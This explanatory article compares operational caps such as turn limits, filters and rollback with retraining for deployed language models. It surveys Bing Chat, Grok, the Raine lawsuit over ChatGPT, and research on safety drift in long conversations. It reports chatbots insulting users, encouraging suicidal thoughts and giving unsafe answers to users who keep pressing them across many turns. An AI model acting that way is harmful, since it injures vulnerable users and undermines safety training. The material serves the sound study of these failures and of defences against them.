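# Operational caps versus retraining as responses to misbehaving AI models

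## What can be changed when a deployed model misbehaves

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by continuing the text it receives. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on these models, as are agents that write software or operate other programs for a user. Developers test a model before releasing it, but some faults appear only in use. An assistant may start to flatter people who need correcting, turn hostile late in a long conversation, or help with a request it should refuse.

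The developer can leave the model unchanged and restrict the service around it, for example by shortening conversations, filtering replies, or limiting messages per hour. These restrictions are called operational caps, and a well-known early case is Microsoft's limit on the length of Bing Chat conversations in February 2023. The developer can also roll back to an earlier version of the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025. A third option is to retrain the model, which means training it further so that it no longer tends to misbehave.

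In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) list in detail the possible responses to a misbehaving deployed model, drawing on how cybersecurity teams handle incidents. They group the responses by what the user loses: access for particular people, frequency of use, features, permitted applications, or the whole model. Resetting a session after a set number of prompts falls in the same group as training a dangerous skill out of the model, because both remove a capability. Whether the model itself changes matters more when choosing between a cap and retraining. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, comes closer to this distinction by separating measures that work through training from those that detect bad use or control access.

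### The layers of a deployed assistant

The weights are the central part of the service. They are numbers learned in training, and a large model has many billions of them. They determine how the model responds to a given input, and therefore its dispositions, meaning what it tends to do in a given kind of situation.

The system prompt contains the developer's standing instructions to the model, written in ordinary prose, on matters such as tone, tools and forbidden subjects. It comes first in the context, which is all the text the model reads before it replies. The rest of the context consists of the user's messages, the model's earlier replies, uploaded documents and results from web searches or other tools.

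Other software runs between the model and the user. An output filter is a separate classifier that checks a reply and can block it. ChatGPT has one for replies that go against the model's safety training, according to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). Routing sends some messages to a different, usually stricter, model. When OpenAI began testing this for emotional conversations, Nick Turley, its head of ChatGPT, said that the switch is temporary and happens message by message (quoted in Willison, 2025). A developer can use both methods. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes a narrow set of higher-risk requests that are either sent to a less capable model or blocked.

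Operators can also change usage limits, such as a rate limit, which caps how much one user or account may use the service in a given period. These limits can affect which weights produce the answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a smaller model taking over once a user reaches the limit.

The outermost layer is access, meaning who may use the service at all. Two products from June 2026 show how much the outer layers matter. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted partners with fewer. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both share the same underlying model.

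### What changes during a conversation

The model keeps no record of a chat between replies. OpenAI's developer documentation describes each request to a model as "independent and stateless", so the software has to supply earlier messages again if the model is to use them. At the second turn (a turn is one user message and the model's reply), the model reads the system prompt, the first message, its own first reply and the new message. By the fiftieth turn, the input holds forty-nine earlier exchanges, and much of it is text the model produced. A developer can store the history on a server so that the customer doesn't have to resend it, but the earlier text still counts as input every time, and OpenAI bills for it.

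According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, the company's main current models have a maximum context of one million tokens (words or pieces of words), and accuracy and recall decline well before that limit. A long session can continue through compaction, which replaces the older part of the context with a summary.

A model with weights *W* and context *c* assigns each possible reply *r* a probability P(*r* | *c*, *W*). During a chat, *c* grows at every turn while *W* stays fixed. A model can therefore learn a new task from examples in its input "without any parameter updates", as Innocenti and Achour (2025) put it in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*. In the theory they extend, the context acts as if it temporarily adjusted part of the network, but the stored weights don't change.

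The same mechanism produces drift, a change in the model's behavior within one conversation as the context fills. In a grave example from OpenAI's 2025 account of its safeguards, ChatGPT may point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, then give an answer that goes against its safeguards after many more messages. OpenAI wrote that parts of the safety training "may degrade" as the exchange grows. The training is still in the weights, but it affects replies to very long inputs less. A model that is polite at turn 3 and rude at turn 60 had both tendencies from the start, and the context determines which one appears. A fresh conversation will probably bring back the polite replies, but the rude ones will probably return if it becomes similarly long.

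A new chat does not always start fresh, though, because text from earlier chats can carry over without changing the model's weights. *Teaching AI to learn*, from the news outlet Transformer, gives the example of Claude's memory, which consists of notes from earlier chats in a separate database that the model can look up as it would an attached file. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a similar system for safety, which keeps short factual notes about earlier warning signs for a limited time and uses them in later conversations.

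Behavior can also change for weeks across a whole service while the weights stay the same. In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, complained that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the product: a shorter default reasoning time, a new system prompt instruction to keep replies short, and a bug that deleted the model's earlier reasoning from the context at every turn. The bug left the agent with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users saw it forget things and repeat itself.

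### How training sets a disposition

In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of it. This gives the model broad abilities but no consistent way of dealing with people. Post-training supplies one, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) outlines the usual two steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model to imitate a broad set of ideal responses written by people or by existing models. In reinforcement learning, the model then writes several responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The signals may cover correctness, helpfulness, safety, and whether users liked the answer. Their relative importance shapes the model's behavior, so adding one signal can unintentionally weaken the effect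 of another. Retraining to fix a fault generally means repeating part of this process with new examples or different rewards.

### What a change at each layer can reach

The layers differ in how much of a fault a change can address, how soon the change takes effect, and how easily the developer can reverse it. The times below are approximate.

| Layer | Typical change | What it can reach | Time needed | Undoing it |
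|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Add or delete an instruction | Every conversation, as far as the model follows the instruction | Hours | Restore the old text |
| Context | End long conversations, or alter what carries over | Faults that depend on accumulated text | Hours for a limit, longer for new software | Lift the limit |
| Filters and routing | Move a threshold, or train a new classifier | Failures that the classifier recognizes | Hours to weeks | Switch it off |
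| Usage limits | Allow fewer messages per hour | The number of failures, but not their rate | Hours | Raise the limit |
| Access | Suspend some users, or everyone | All failures among the people excluded | Hours | Reopen the service |
| Weights, by rollback | Return to an earlier version | Faults that the newer version introduced | About a day | Redeploy the newer version |
| Weights, by retraining | Train further and release the result | The disposition itself, and possibly others | Usually days to months | Roll back |

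In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI changed the system prompt on a Sunday night and the next day began a rollback that took around 24 hours. xAI also changed the prompt first in July 2025, when its Grok 4 model turned out to be looking up Elon Musk's opinions before answering sensitive questions. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) quotes the company as saying that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works", which implies that the new prompt was a stopgap.

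A change that is easy to undo can still do damage before anyone notices. The Claude Code instruction on short replies told the model to write no more than 25 words between tool calls. Anthropic tested it for weeks without finding a problem, then shipped it on April 16. Broader tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

Adding a filter takes longer when the developer has to build a new one. On June 12, 2026, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 because of a reported way to bypass its safeguards, and Anthropic suspended access for all users at once. By June 30 it had trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. Suspension is the fastest measure and the least targeted. It is technically simple to reverse, but O'Brien and colleagues point out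 that it can break the applications customers have built on the model and drive those customers to a competitor.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model with 32 billion weights, indicates how long retraining might take. Pretraining took about 47 days and post-training about 9, on a cluster with 1,024 specialized processors. Supervised fine-tuning took about 2 of those 9 days, and the final reinforcement learning runs took about 5. A developer with a faulty assistant would normally repeat only post-training, but the repair would probably take longer than 9 days, because the Olmo team had already worked out its recipe on smaller models and did not have to find the cause of a fault first.

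Retraining is slow for most services, but some developers can do it within hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that the software company Cursor can release new weights for its coding model as often as every five hours. Each cycle collects users' reactions to the current version, converts them into rewards, adjusts the weights and runs a set of tests before release. Fixing a fault this quickly requires a pipeline already in place, and the fault must show up in users' reactions within hours.

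Most services keep a model's weights fixed between releases. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out that this helps with safety testing, because the model tested is the same one that users will get, and the result holds until the next update. Retraining and rollback both replace that model, so the developer has to test again.

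Some faults come from a model's instructions rather than its weights. xAI traced another Grok episode of July 2025, in which the chatbot posted offensive messages on X, to an update that had reintroduced old instructions. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the update was live for 16 hours before the company disabled the bot. Deleting the instructions fixes a fault of this kind, though a model less ready to follow them might still be preferable. The choice between capping and retraining becomes hard when the fault lies in the model's disposition.

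### Counting the expected harm

A simple piece of accounting puts the responses on a common scale:

expected harm = number of exposures × chance of failure per exposure × harm per failure

An exposure is one occasion when the fault could appear. Depending on the fault, it may be a message, a whole conversation, or a single action by an agent.

Suppose a service has a million exposures a day and fails in one of every 10,000, or 100 times a day. A rate limit that halves use cuts failures to 50 but also removes half of the useful replies. With a filter that catches nine failures in ten, the model still fails 100 times, but only 10 failures reach users. Retraining that cuts the chance of failure by 80% leaves 20 failures, with no loss of use. A cut of that size is plausible, as OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports a 65–80% reduction in undesired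 replies after one such effort. But a cap can start the same day, while if retraining takes nine days, the service produces 900 failures in the meantime.

A cap works much better when failures cluster. For example, a model might handle a million turns a day, with 2% of them coming after the thirtieth turn of a conversation, and fail once in 1,000 of those late turns but once in 100,000 earlier ones. The late turns would produce 20 failures a day and the earlier turns about 10, so ending every conversation at turn 30 would remove about two thirds of the failures and only 2% of the use. The cap removes the turns where failure is most likely without changing the chance of failure at any given turn, so the developer needs to know what triggers the fault before choosing a restriction.

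Rollback replaces the misbehaving model with an older version, which has its own failure rate. The developer knows that rate from experience, which is an advantage over a newly trained model, but rollback also brings back any faults that the newer version had fixed. If the current fault has been there all along, there may be no sound version to return to.

Some caps reduce the damage a model's mistakes cause. O'Brien and colleagues list limits on an agent's tools and on its freedom to act without approval. For example, an agent without a tool for deleting files cannot delete the wrong ones by mistake.

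The formula treats the chance of failure as a property of the model, but people who want the model to fail will search for inputs that make it do so. It also leaves out the value of the use that a cap prevents. And where one failure could be catastrophic, even a very small number of exposures may be too many. Still, the formula shows that a cap doesn't make the model less likely to fail on each exposure, so if the developer lifts the cap, the old number of failures returns. Relying on a cap may be tolerable for a few weeks while a retrained model is on its way, or even permanently if the fault is mild and appears only in conditions that few users need.

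## Finding out what triggers the fault

The trigger of a fault may be the length of the conversation, the topic, pressure from the user, or the version of the model. A cap can only act on something the service can detect. A turn limit uses the number of turns, which the software can always count. A filter on a subject needs a classifier to recognize the subject, and classifiers make mistakes.

The model version is the easiest trigger to check. The developer runs the same conversations through the old and new weights, several times each because replies vary. It is important to keep the system prompt and surrounding software the same, as the Claude Code complaints of early 2026 showed. If only the new version fails, rolling back should help.

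Testing whether topic or pressure triggers the fault takes more work. The developer can compare failure rates on different subjects at the same point in a conversation, or compare a request made once with the same request made ten times. Length is harder to isolate because almost everything else changes as a conversation goes on: the user reveals more, the subject shifts, and the model's replies accumulate in the context. A turn limit is also one of the easiest caps to build, so developers may be tempted to blame length without checking.

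### A user who keeps pressing

Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, measured how safely three models responded to a user who kept pursuing a harmful request. The models were OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and Google's Gemma-4-26B, all with weights that anyone can download. One request was for medical guidance that should come from a professional, and the other was for dangerous information about building weapons. A second copy of the model being tested played the user. A safety classifier, Llama Guard 4, labeled every reply safe or unsafe.

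The results are given by "depth", which counts messages from both sides, starting with the user's opening request at depth 0. The model's first reply is at depth 1, its 6th at depth 11, and its 51st at depth 101, so the longest conversations ran for 51 turns.

For conversations up to depth 11, Salmani and Lewis followed every branch of a tree. The model wrote two replies to each message and the simulated user wrote two answers to each reply, which produced 2,048 conversations. They built ten of these trees for each model and request. A tree of depth 101 would be too large to build, so for the long conversations they followed 2,500 single paths per model and request.

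| Model | Request | Safe at first reply | Safe at 6th reply (depth 11) | Safe at 51st reply (depth 101) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

The share of safe replies fell from 85–100% at the first turn to 38–61% at depth 11 (the sixth reply) and 15–44% at depth 101 (the 51st). The decline began around depth 3 or 4, by the second or third reply. Averaged over the six rows, the safe share dropped 47 percentage points by the sixth reply and another 19 over the next 45 replies.

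Because the drop comes early, a six-turn limit would have ended these conversations when 39–62% of replies were already unsafe. A stricter limit would work better, but a persistent user can start a new chat. Gemma's first reply to the medical request was safe 85% of the time. If each attempt were independent, a user who opened ten new chats would have an 80% chance of getting at least one unsafe reply (1 − 0.85¹⁰).

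Salmani and Lewis warn against attributing the pattern in the table to conversation length. The number of turns, the user's accumulated messages and the model's earlier replies all grew together, and the experiment cannot separate their effects. As the conversations went on, the classifier generally labeled more of the simulated user's messages safe, while the model's replies kept getting worse, so the harmfulness of the latest message can't explain the decline by itself. The model may be building on concessions it has already made.

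But as Salmani and Lewis point out, a message that looks harmless alone can still serve a harmful goal by referring back to earlier ones. A filter that checks one message at a time could miss this kind of pressure, and they suggest safeguards that add up the risk across the whole conversation.

These percentages are not reliable estimates for a commercial assistant. The models are fairly small, there were only two requests, and every simulated user was adversarial. One automated judge assigned all the labels, and hostile material earlier in a conversation may affect how it scores a late reply. The conversations also continued after the first unsafe reply, whereas a real user who got an answer might stop. The shape of the decline is better evidence than any single number, because it was similar for all three models and both requests.

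### Drift measured inside the model

Conversations can also go wrong without anyone intending it. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text. Unlike the weights, activations vary with the input, so they can reveal a change during a conversation.

The team worked with Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 characters, from consultants and reviewers to ghosts and tricksters, and recorded its average activations as it answered a standard set of 240 questions. They also recorded its activations in its usual role as a helpful assistant. They then subtracted the characters' average from the assistant's average to get a direction they call the Assistant Axis. A reply's position along this axis indicates how close the model is to its normal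 role, and drift appears as movement away from the assistant end.

They then ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas: coding, writing, therapy-like support, and philosophical discussion about AI. Another AI model played the user. The models moved slightly but stayed within their normal range in coding and writing, and moved well outside it in therapy and philosophy. This happened with all three models and with each of three simulated users. Length alone can't explain the difference, because the coding conversations had the same 15-turn maximum.

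The likely reason is the kind of message users send in each area. Using about 15,000 user messages, Lu and colleagues found that the meaning of the latest message explained 53–77% of the variation in the position of the model's next reply. Bounded tasks, technical questions, requests for edits and practical how-to questions kept the model near its normal role. Messages that disclosed emotional distress, or pressed the model to describe its own inner experience, moved it away. Coding conversations consist mostly of messages that keep the model near its role, while therapy and philosophy conversations contain many that move it away. The latest message mattered more than the model's previous position, although what a user writes also depends on the conversation so far.

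Drift doesn't always make a model harmful. In another experiment, the team gave Qwen a character in the first turn and asked a harmful question in the second. The further the first reply was from the assistant end, the more often the second was harmful, but the correlation was moderate (0.39–0.52). The angel and demon characters were about equally far from the assistant end, but the demon gave more harmful answers. The effect appeared within two turns, so a turn limit would do little to prevent it.

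Drift can also reverse. In one case study, Qwen started out in an unethical role and consistently answered harmful questions. A series of ordinary requests for explanations then brought it back to its normal range, and it refused the next harmful question in half of the reruns. Ending that conversation earlier would have cut off the safer part.

Lu and colleagues also tried limiting the drift directly, with a method they call activation capping:

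h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

*h* stands for the activations at one layer of the network, *v* is the Assistant Axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position along it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If the position is 3 and τ is 5, the formula adds 2 to bring it up to 5. If the position is 6, the formula changes nothing. Like an operational cap, the method leaves the weights unchanged, but it acts inside the model, while an operational cap acts from outside.

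The researchers set the threshold near the assistant's typical position and applied it to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. On 1,100 role-play prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, this cut the rate of harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

Those prompts were not long conversations, and the only evidence on conversations that drifted is a few case studies. In one, Qwen encouraged a user's growing belief that they were discovering a new kind of mind. With the limit in place, it hedged and steered the user toward healthier behavior. In another, Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind, while the limited version identified the distress and suggested contact with other people. The team replayed the same user messages both times, so the cases don't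 show how a person would have responded to the better replies.

Developers may find the measurement as useful as the limit. Lu and colleagues suggest using a model's position on the axis as a live signal of drift. A service could then intervene when drift appears instead of stopping every conversation at the same turn. The method still needs testing with human users and on stronger models, since the three studied were open models without reasoning training.

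### Assigned characters that fade

A long conversation can make a model safer. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) used the system prompt to assign eight fictional characters, including a vampire and the computer HAL 9000, to seven models. The models included Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and open models of various sizes. Each dialogue ran for more than 100 turns. The researchers asked the same test questions after ten versions of each dialogue, ranging from an empty history to the complete one. Keeping the questions fixed while the history grew gives better control than following a live conversation.

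At the start of the dialogues, models playing a character complied with harmful requests more often than the same models without one. As the dialogues went on, they refused more of these requests and approached the refusal rate of the models without characters. They also gradually lost the characters' style and background knowledge, especially when the user asked for practical help rather than asking about the character's life. In dialogues about the character, however, the models also came to refuse harmless questions more often.

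The contrast with Salmani and Lewis probably comes from what filled the context. Salmani and Lewis filled it with repeated attempts to get the same harmful answer. In *Persistent Personas?* the history was harmless, with interview questions in some dialogues and requests for recipes or travel plans in others, and a harmful question came only at the end. The models and tests also differ, so the comparison is loose, but it counts against the idea that a long context alone makes a model unsafe. Length may still affect answer quality. In the dialogues with practical requests, answers to general instructions improved at first and then got worse, whether or not the model had been given a character.

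An older experiment may explain the fading. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds. Each copy had its own instruction, such as always answering in French, and a test question at each round checked whether it still complied. Across 200 conversations, Meta's LLaMA2-chat-70B gradually stopped following its own instruction and began to adopt the other copy's. GPT-3.5 drifted as well.

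Li and colleagues suspected that attention decay causes instruction drift. When a model produces a word, it assigns a weight to each earlier piece of text, and these attention weights add up to 1. In a smaller LLaMA2 model, the system prompt's share stayed nearly level within a reply but dropped sharply from one turn to the next. They showed that this drop accompanies instruction drift, but not that it causes the drift. The models are also very old, so the eight-round figure can't be used to predict when a current assistant would drift.

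If a system prompt does lose influence as the context fills, a model whose prompt gives it a risky character becomes safer, while a model that relies on the prompt for a safety rule becomes less safe. In the second case, the developer could repeat the rule later in the context and let the conversation continue. Li and colleagues tested repeating the system prompt before user messages, as well as their own method, which increases the model's attention to the prompt without retraining.

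### Long conversations in public use

In August 2025, OpenAI admitted that the safety training of ChatGPT, a service in public use, may degrade over long exchanges. It wrote that its safeguards work "more reliably in common, short exchanges", but it published no failure rates by turn and no comparison between topics, so outsiders could not tell whether length was the cause. Separately, OpenAI said that its classifiers had underestimated the severity of some content and failed to block it. ChatGPT already suggested a break during very long sessions, but users could continue. The company later reported better results in long conversations after retraining.

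The statement appeared on August 26, 2025, the day Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Their son Adam had died by suicide that April, at 16. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025), filed in San Francisco, includes claims for defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. Adam's parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from telling his family about them.

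They also allege that OpenAI's own systems flagged 377 messages (Arshad, 2025, *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*). According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the complaint alleges that the company had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm.

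OpenAI denies responsibility. Its answer to the court said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, according to MLex's summary, *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) adds that the complaint quoted selected parts of the chats that need more context. California has since coordinated several lawsuits over GPT-4o in one proceeding, according to the *Case Update* from Tech Justice Law Project, which represents the Raines. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that other plaintiffs have followed, including eight state attorneys general who sued in October 2026 over a range of alleged violations.

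A model can give the right advice many times and still fail at other times, so the number of correct referrals doesn't show whether the safeguards weakened. The allegation about flagged messages matters more for choosing a cap. If it is true, the service could already recognize the topic, and a safeguard tied to the topic could have acted before a conversation became long. The parents also describe about seven months of use. A limit on one chat doesn't cover a person who returns day after day, and OpenAI said in its statement that it was working on safeguards that would carry over between chats.

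### Separating length from content

A developer will probably begin with records of real conversations, which can make length seem to cause the fault when it doesn't. Suppose 90% of conversations are about coding and 10% are about emotional problems. The model fails in 1 of every 10,000 coding turns and 20 of every 10,000 emotional ones, however long the conversation has run. At the first turn, the overall rate is about 3 in 10,000. If a tenth of the coding conversations and nine tenths of the emotional ones reach turn 30, half of the conversations still running are emotional, and the overall rate is more than 10 in 10,000.

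A graph of the failure rate by turn would show it more than tripling, even though no conversation had become riskier. A limit at turn 30 would mostly interrupt people with emotional problems, who could open a new chat and face the same risk there.

The developer can avoid this error by putting the same final question after four histories: short and harmless, long and harmless, short and troubling, and long and troubling. If failures rise when a harmless history gets longer, length has its own effect. If they rise only when the history is troubling, and by the same amount whether it is short or long, the content is the cause. Length and content can also interact, in which case the long and troubling history produces far more failures than either factor would alone.

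Several recent experiments use parts of this design. *Is Length Really A Liability?* (2026) asked each of 999 yes-or-no questions at turn 1, 6, 11, 16 or 21.

 The answers are easy to score and don't depend on the earlier conversation, though the test measures accuracy rather than safety.

The model's own earlier replies need a separate check. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) replaced those replies with neutral text, either short or repeated to match the length of the original reply. If a model improves only with the short text, the length of its earlier replies was the problem. If it improves with both, the problem was their content.

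Researchers can also work from existing conversations. *DelusionEval* (2026), which measures behaviors linked to users' delusions, varied how many earlier messages the model could see and, for each number, used only conversations that had that many messages available. It also separately estimated how much the behavior depended on the model having shown it before. Without that estimate, a model that repeats its own mistakes would look like one that fails because the conversation is long.

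If conversation length is the trigger, a turn limit is a sensible cap, and the developer can set it just below the point where the failure rate starts to climb. It may be better to count tokens than turns, because a single uploaded document can add more text than fifty short messages.

If the trigger is pressure or the model's own earlier concessions, a turn limit can still help by clearing the history. The limit would have to be short, judging by how early the decline began in Salmani and Lewis's experiment, and it would fail if the old material returned through memory or a summary. Detecting repeated attempts at the same goal would affect fewer ordinary users than a turn limit would. If the fault depends on topic, a turn limit is a poor substitute for a filter or routing, because the first message of a new chat can bring the topic back.

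Clearing the history also makes some answers worse. *Beyond the Final Prompt* (2026) compared a model's answers to the last message of a conversation with and without the earlier turns. An estimated 44.7% of the answers differed materially. The answer with the full conversation scored higher on user satisfaction in 36.2% of cases and lower in 6.0%, so for most users the earlier turns are useful or harmless.

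How many people a turn limit would inconvenience depends on where it is set. The 100-turn dialogues in *Persistent Personas?* were longer than 99.99% of those in WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot conversations. A 100-turn limit would therefore inconvenience almost nobody, but it would also leave nearly every conversation unchanged, including those in which the model starts to fail at the second or third reply.

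## Limiting how long a conversation can run

In February 2023, Microsoft chose a far lower limit of five turns for the chatbot in its Bing search engine. The company had opened the chatbot to a limited group of testers earlier that month. It ran on GPT-4, which OpenAI did not release publicly until March. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), an account of the company's safety measures, lists the model's inputs for each reply: the user's message, the recent conversation, the top search results, and a system prompt that Microsoft called the metaprompt.

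### How Bing Chat went wrong

Matt O'Brien, a reporter for the Associated Press, was testing the chatbot when it began complaining about news coverage of its errors. According to GBH's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some crazy and unhinged things* (2023), it went on to call him ugly, short and overweight, and then to compare him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin. O'Brien wrote in *Is Bing too belligerent?* that a growing number of people were reporting similar treatment.

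Kevin Roose of the New York Times had a two-hour chat with Bing's chatbot in which the replies included declarations of love. Roose described it in *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, which also quotes Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer. Scott thought the chat's length and wide range might have contributed to the replies, and said the company might experiment with limiting conversations. He did not know why the model had produced those particular replies.

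Scott also said that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab." But Fortune (2023) reported that an earlier version of the chatbot had sent hostile messages to a user in India months before the launch, so there had been at least one warning.

A little over a week after the launch, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* reported that in "long, extended chat sessions of 15 or more questions", replies could become repetitive and users could provoke replies that were unhelpful or in the wrong tone. The company suspected that a very long chat could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the tone of the user's messages.

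A turn limit is well suited to a model that gets confused, since confusion should get worse as questions accumulate. It works less well when the model copies a user's tone, because a hostile user can set the tone in the first message. Microsoft believed that provoking the chatbot took a lot of prompting. If so, a short limit would help with copied tone too. But the company gave no failure rates by turn, so its figure of 15 questions is an impression from one week of testing rather than a measured threshold.

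### From five turns to thirty

OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023) reported that on February 17 Microsoft limited Bing Chat to 5 turns per session and 50 per day. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new topic with an empty context. In its announcement, Microsoft wrote that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns, and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. The company seems to have based the five-turn limit on how many turns a search needs, not on when the chatbot began to misbehave.

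The 1% figure understates how many conversations the five-turn limit cut short, because it covers only those with at least 50 messages. If Microsoft counted messages from both sides, 50 messages make 25 turns, so the figure leaves out conversations that would have run for 6 to 24 turns. Microsoft gave no figure for those.

Many users asked for longer chats, and four days after setting the limits Microsoft raised them to 6 turns per session and 60 per day, according to OnMSFT's *Microsoft loosens the guardrails for its Bing chat bot following restrictive weekend* (2023). Microsoft explained in *The new Bing and Edge* that it had imposed the original limit after "a handful of cases" of a kind that internal testing would not typically find. It raised the session limit five more times by June.

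| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| February 17 | 5 | 50 |
| February 21 | 6 | 60 |
| February 24 | 6 | 100 |
| By March 4 | 8 | 100 |
| March 7 | 8 | 120 |
| March 8 | 10 | 120 |
| March 17 | 15 | 150 |
| Late March | 20 | 200 |
| June 1 | 30 | 300 |

The original limit on session length was a third of the length at which Microsoft had said problems appeared. Microsoft raised the limit to that length on March 17 and had doubled it by June. At every stage, a user could run at least ten full-length sessions a day, so the daily limit did little to stop someone from starting a new session.

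The effect of the turn limit is hard to judge because Microsoft changed much else in the meantime. Within days of the first limit, the chatbot was also declining personal questions, even "How are you?", according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back*. Any calmer behavior could have come from the block on personal subjects.

MSPoweruser's *New ChatGPT AI Bing now supports 100 chats per day* (2023) reports that the daily limit reached 100 on February 24. Microsoft announced a tagging system the same day. It labels the parts of the context so that the model can distinguish the user's words from its own and from search results, which addresses the confusion Microsoft had named as a cause. gHacks' *Bing Chat AI's new tagging system improves interactions significantly* (2023) reports that Mikhail Parakhin, the head of Microsoft's advertising and web services, called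 the system a prerequisite for raising the turn limit.

Microsoft followed with a new system prompt, version 96, on February 28. Parakhin promised fewer unexplained refusals and invented facts, according to Neowin's *Microsoft rolls out Bing Chat v96* (2023). Users then got a choice of tones and a counter of their remaining turns. Microsoft also said it had improved behaviors that made replies "appear defensive or adversarial".

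Neowin's *Bing Chat now has eight turns for each session* reported that the session limit had reached eight turns by then. Parakhin wrote that it "Seems to be holding up fine", in a message quoted in Endicott's *Bing Chat limits have been raised to 10 chats per session*. When the limit went to 10, another Microsoft executive, Yusuf Mehdi, credited steady engineering progress on quality, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft is slowly lifting Bing Chat's restrictive turn limits* (2023).

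Microsoft raised the limit to 15 turns per conversation alongside a larger context window for the "Creative" tone, which its *Bing Preview Release Notes* (2023) said would allow longer conversations. It tested a 20-turn limit over a weekend before adopting it, according to Neowin's *Microsoft Bing Chat is testing 200 daily turns and 20 in-session turns* (2023). Neowin's *Microsoft rolling out Bing Chat v98* (2023) dates a further system prompt to April 5. In June, Neowin's *Microsoft Bing Chat expands to 300 daily turns and 30 in-session turns* (2023) reported that the limit had risen to 30.

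Most of these changes concern the model's instructions, or the layout and size of its context. Microsoft also mentioned "improvements in the model" without describing them, so it may have retrained the model as well. Outsiders can't tell from the timeline whether the hostile tendency was gone by June or only harder to trigger. Raising the limit in small steps was sensible either way, because each step allowed only a few more turns and Microsoft could have quickly lowered the limit again if the hostility had returned.

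In April, Microsoft still named the turn limit as its remedy for "conversational drift" and was evaluating other remedies. In June, according to its release notes, it let users reopen and continue chats that had hit the old limit. It evidently no longer saw a need to clear the context after 20 turns.

By September, Parakhin was writing that "Nobody hits 30" (Search Engine Roundtable, 2023). The limit now mainly slowed bots and reminded people to start a new chat for a new topic. Software could have detected a change of topic automatically, but Parakhin pointed out that this would take an extra call to a model and slow the service. In April 2024, Microsoft removed the limits from Copilot for Microsoft 365, its assistant for business customers, and gave those customers priority access to a newer model, GPT-4 Turbo.

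### Long coding sessions and compaction

A limit of five or even thirty turns would make a programming agent nearly useless. Its sessions can last for hours, and a single user turn may set off many steps in which the agent reads files, runs commands and edits code. Compaction is less disruptive because it shortens the context without ending the session.

Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, tested whether an agent's manner changes over such sessions and whether compaction restores it. They collected 57 real sessions from 29 volunteers. Claude Code accounted for 32 sessions and Codex CLI, OpenAI's equivalent, for 25. The sessions ranged from 28 to 2,484 user turns. Compaction occurred 169 times across 42 of them.

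Asking a test question in the middle of a session would change the context, so the team copied the context at chosen points, asked the question in the copy, and then discarded the copy. The main test had five questions, such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?" A fresh assistant typically answers that it has no preferences, while one that has drifted may pick Python. A judge model scored each answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully in the usual manner).

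The team needed to know whether length alone would have the same effect. For each snapshot they also asked the questions after meaningless filler text with the same number of characters and the same turn structure. The measure of drift is the difference:

drift gap = average score after filler − average score after the real session

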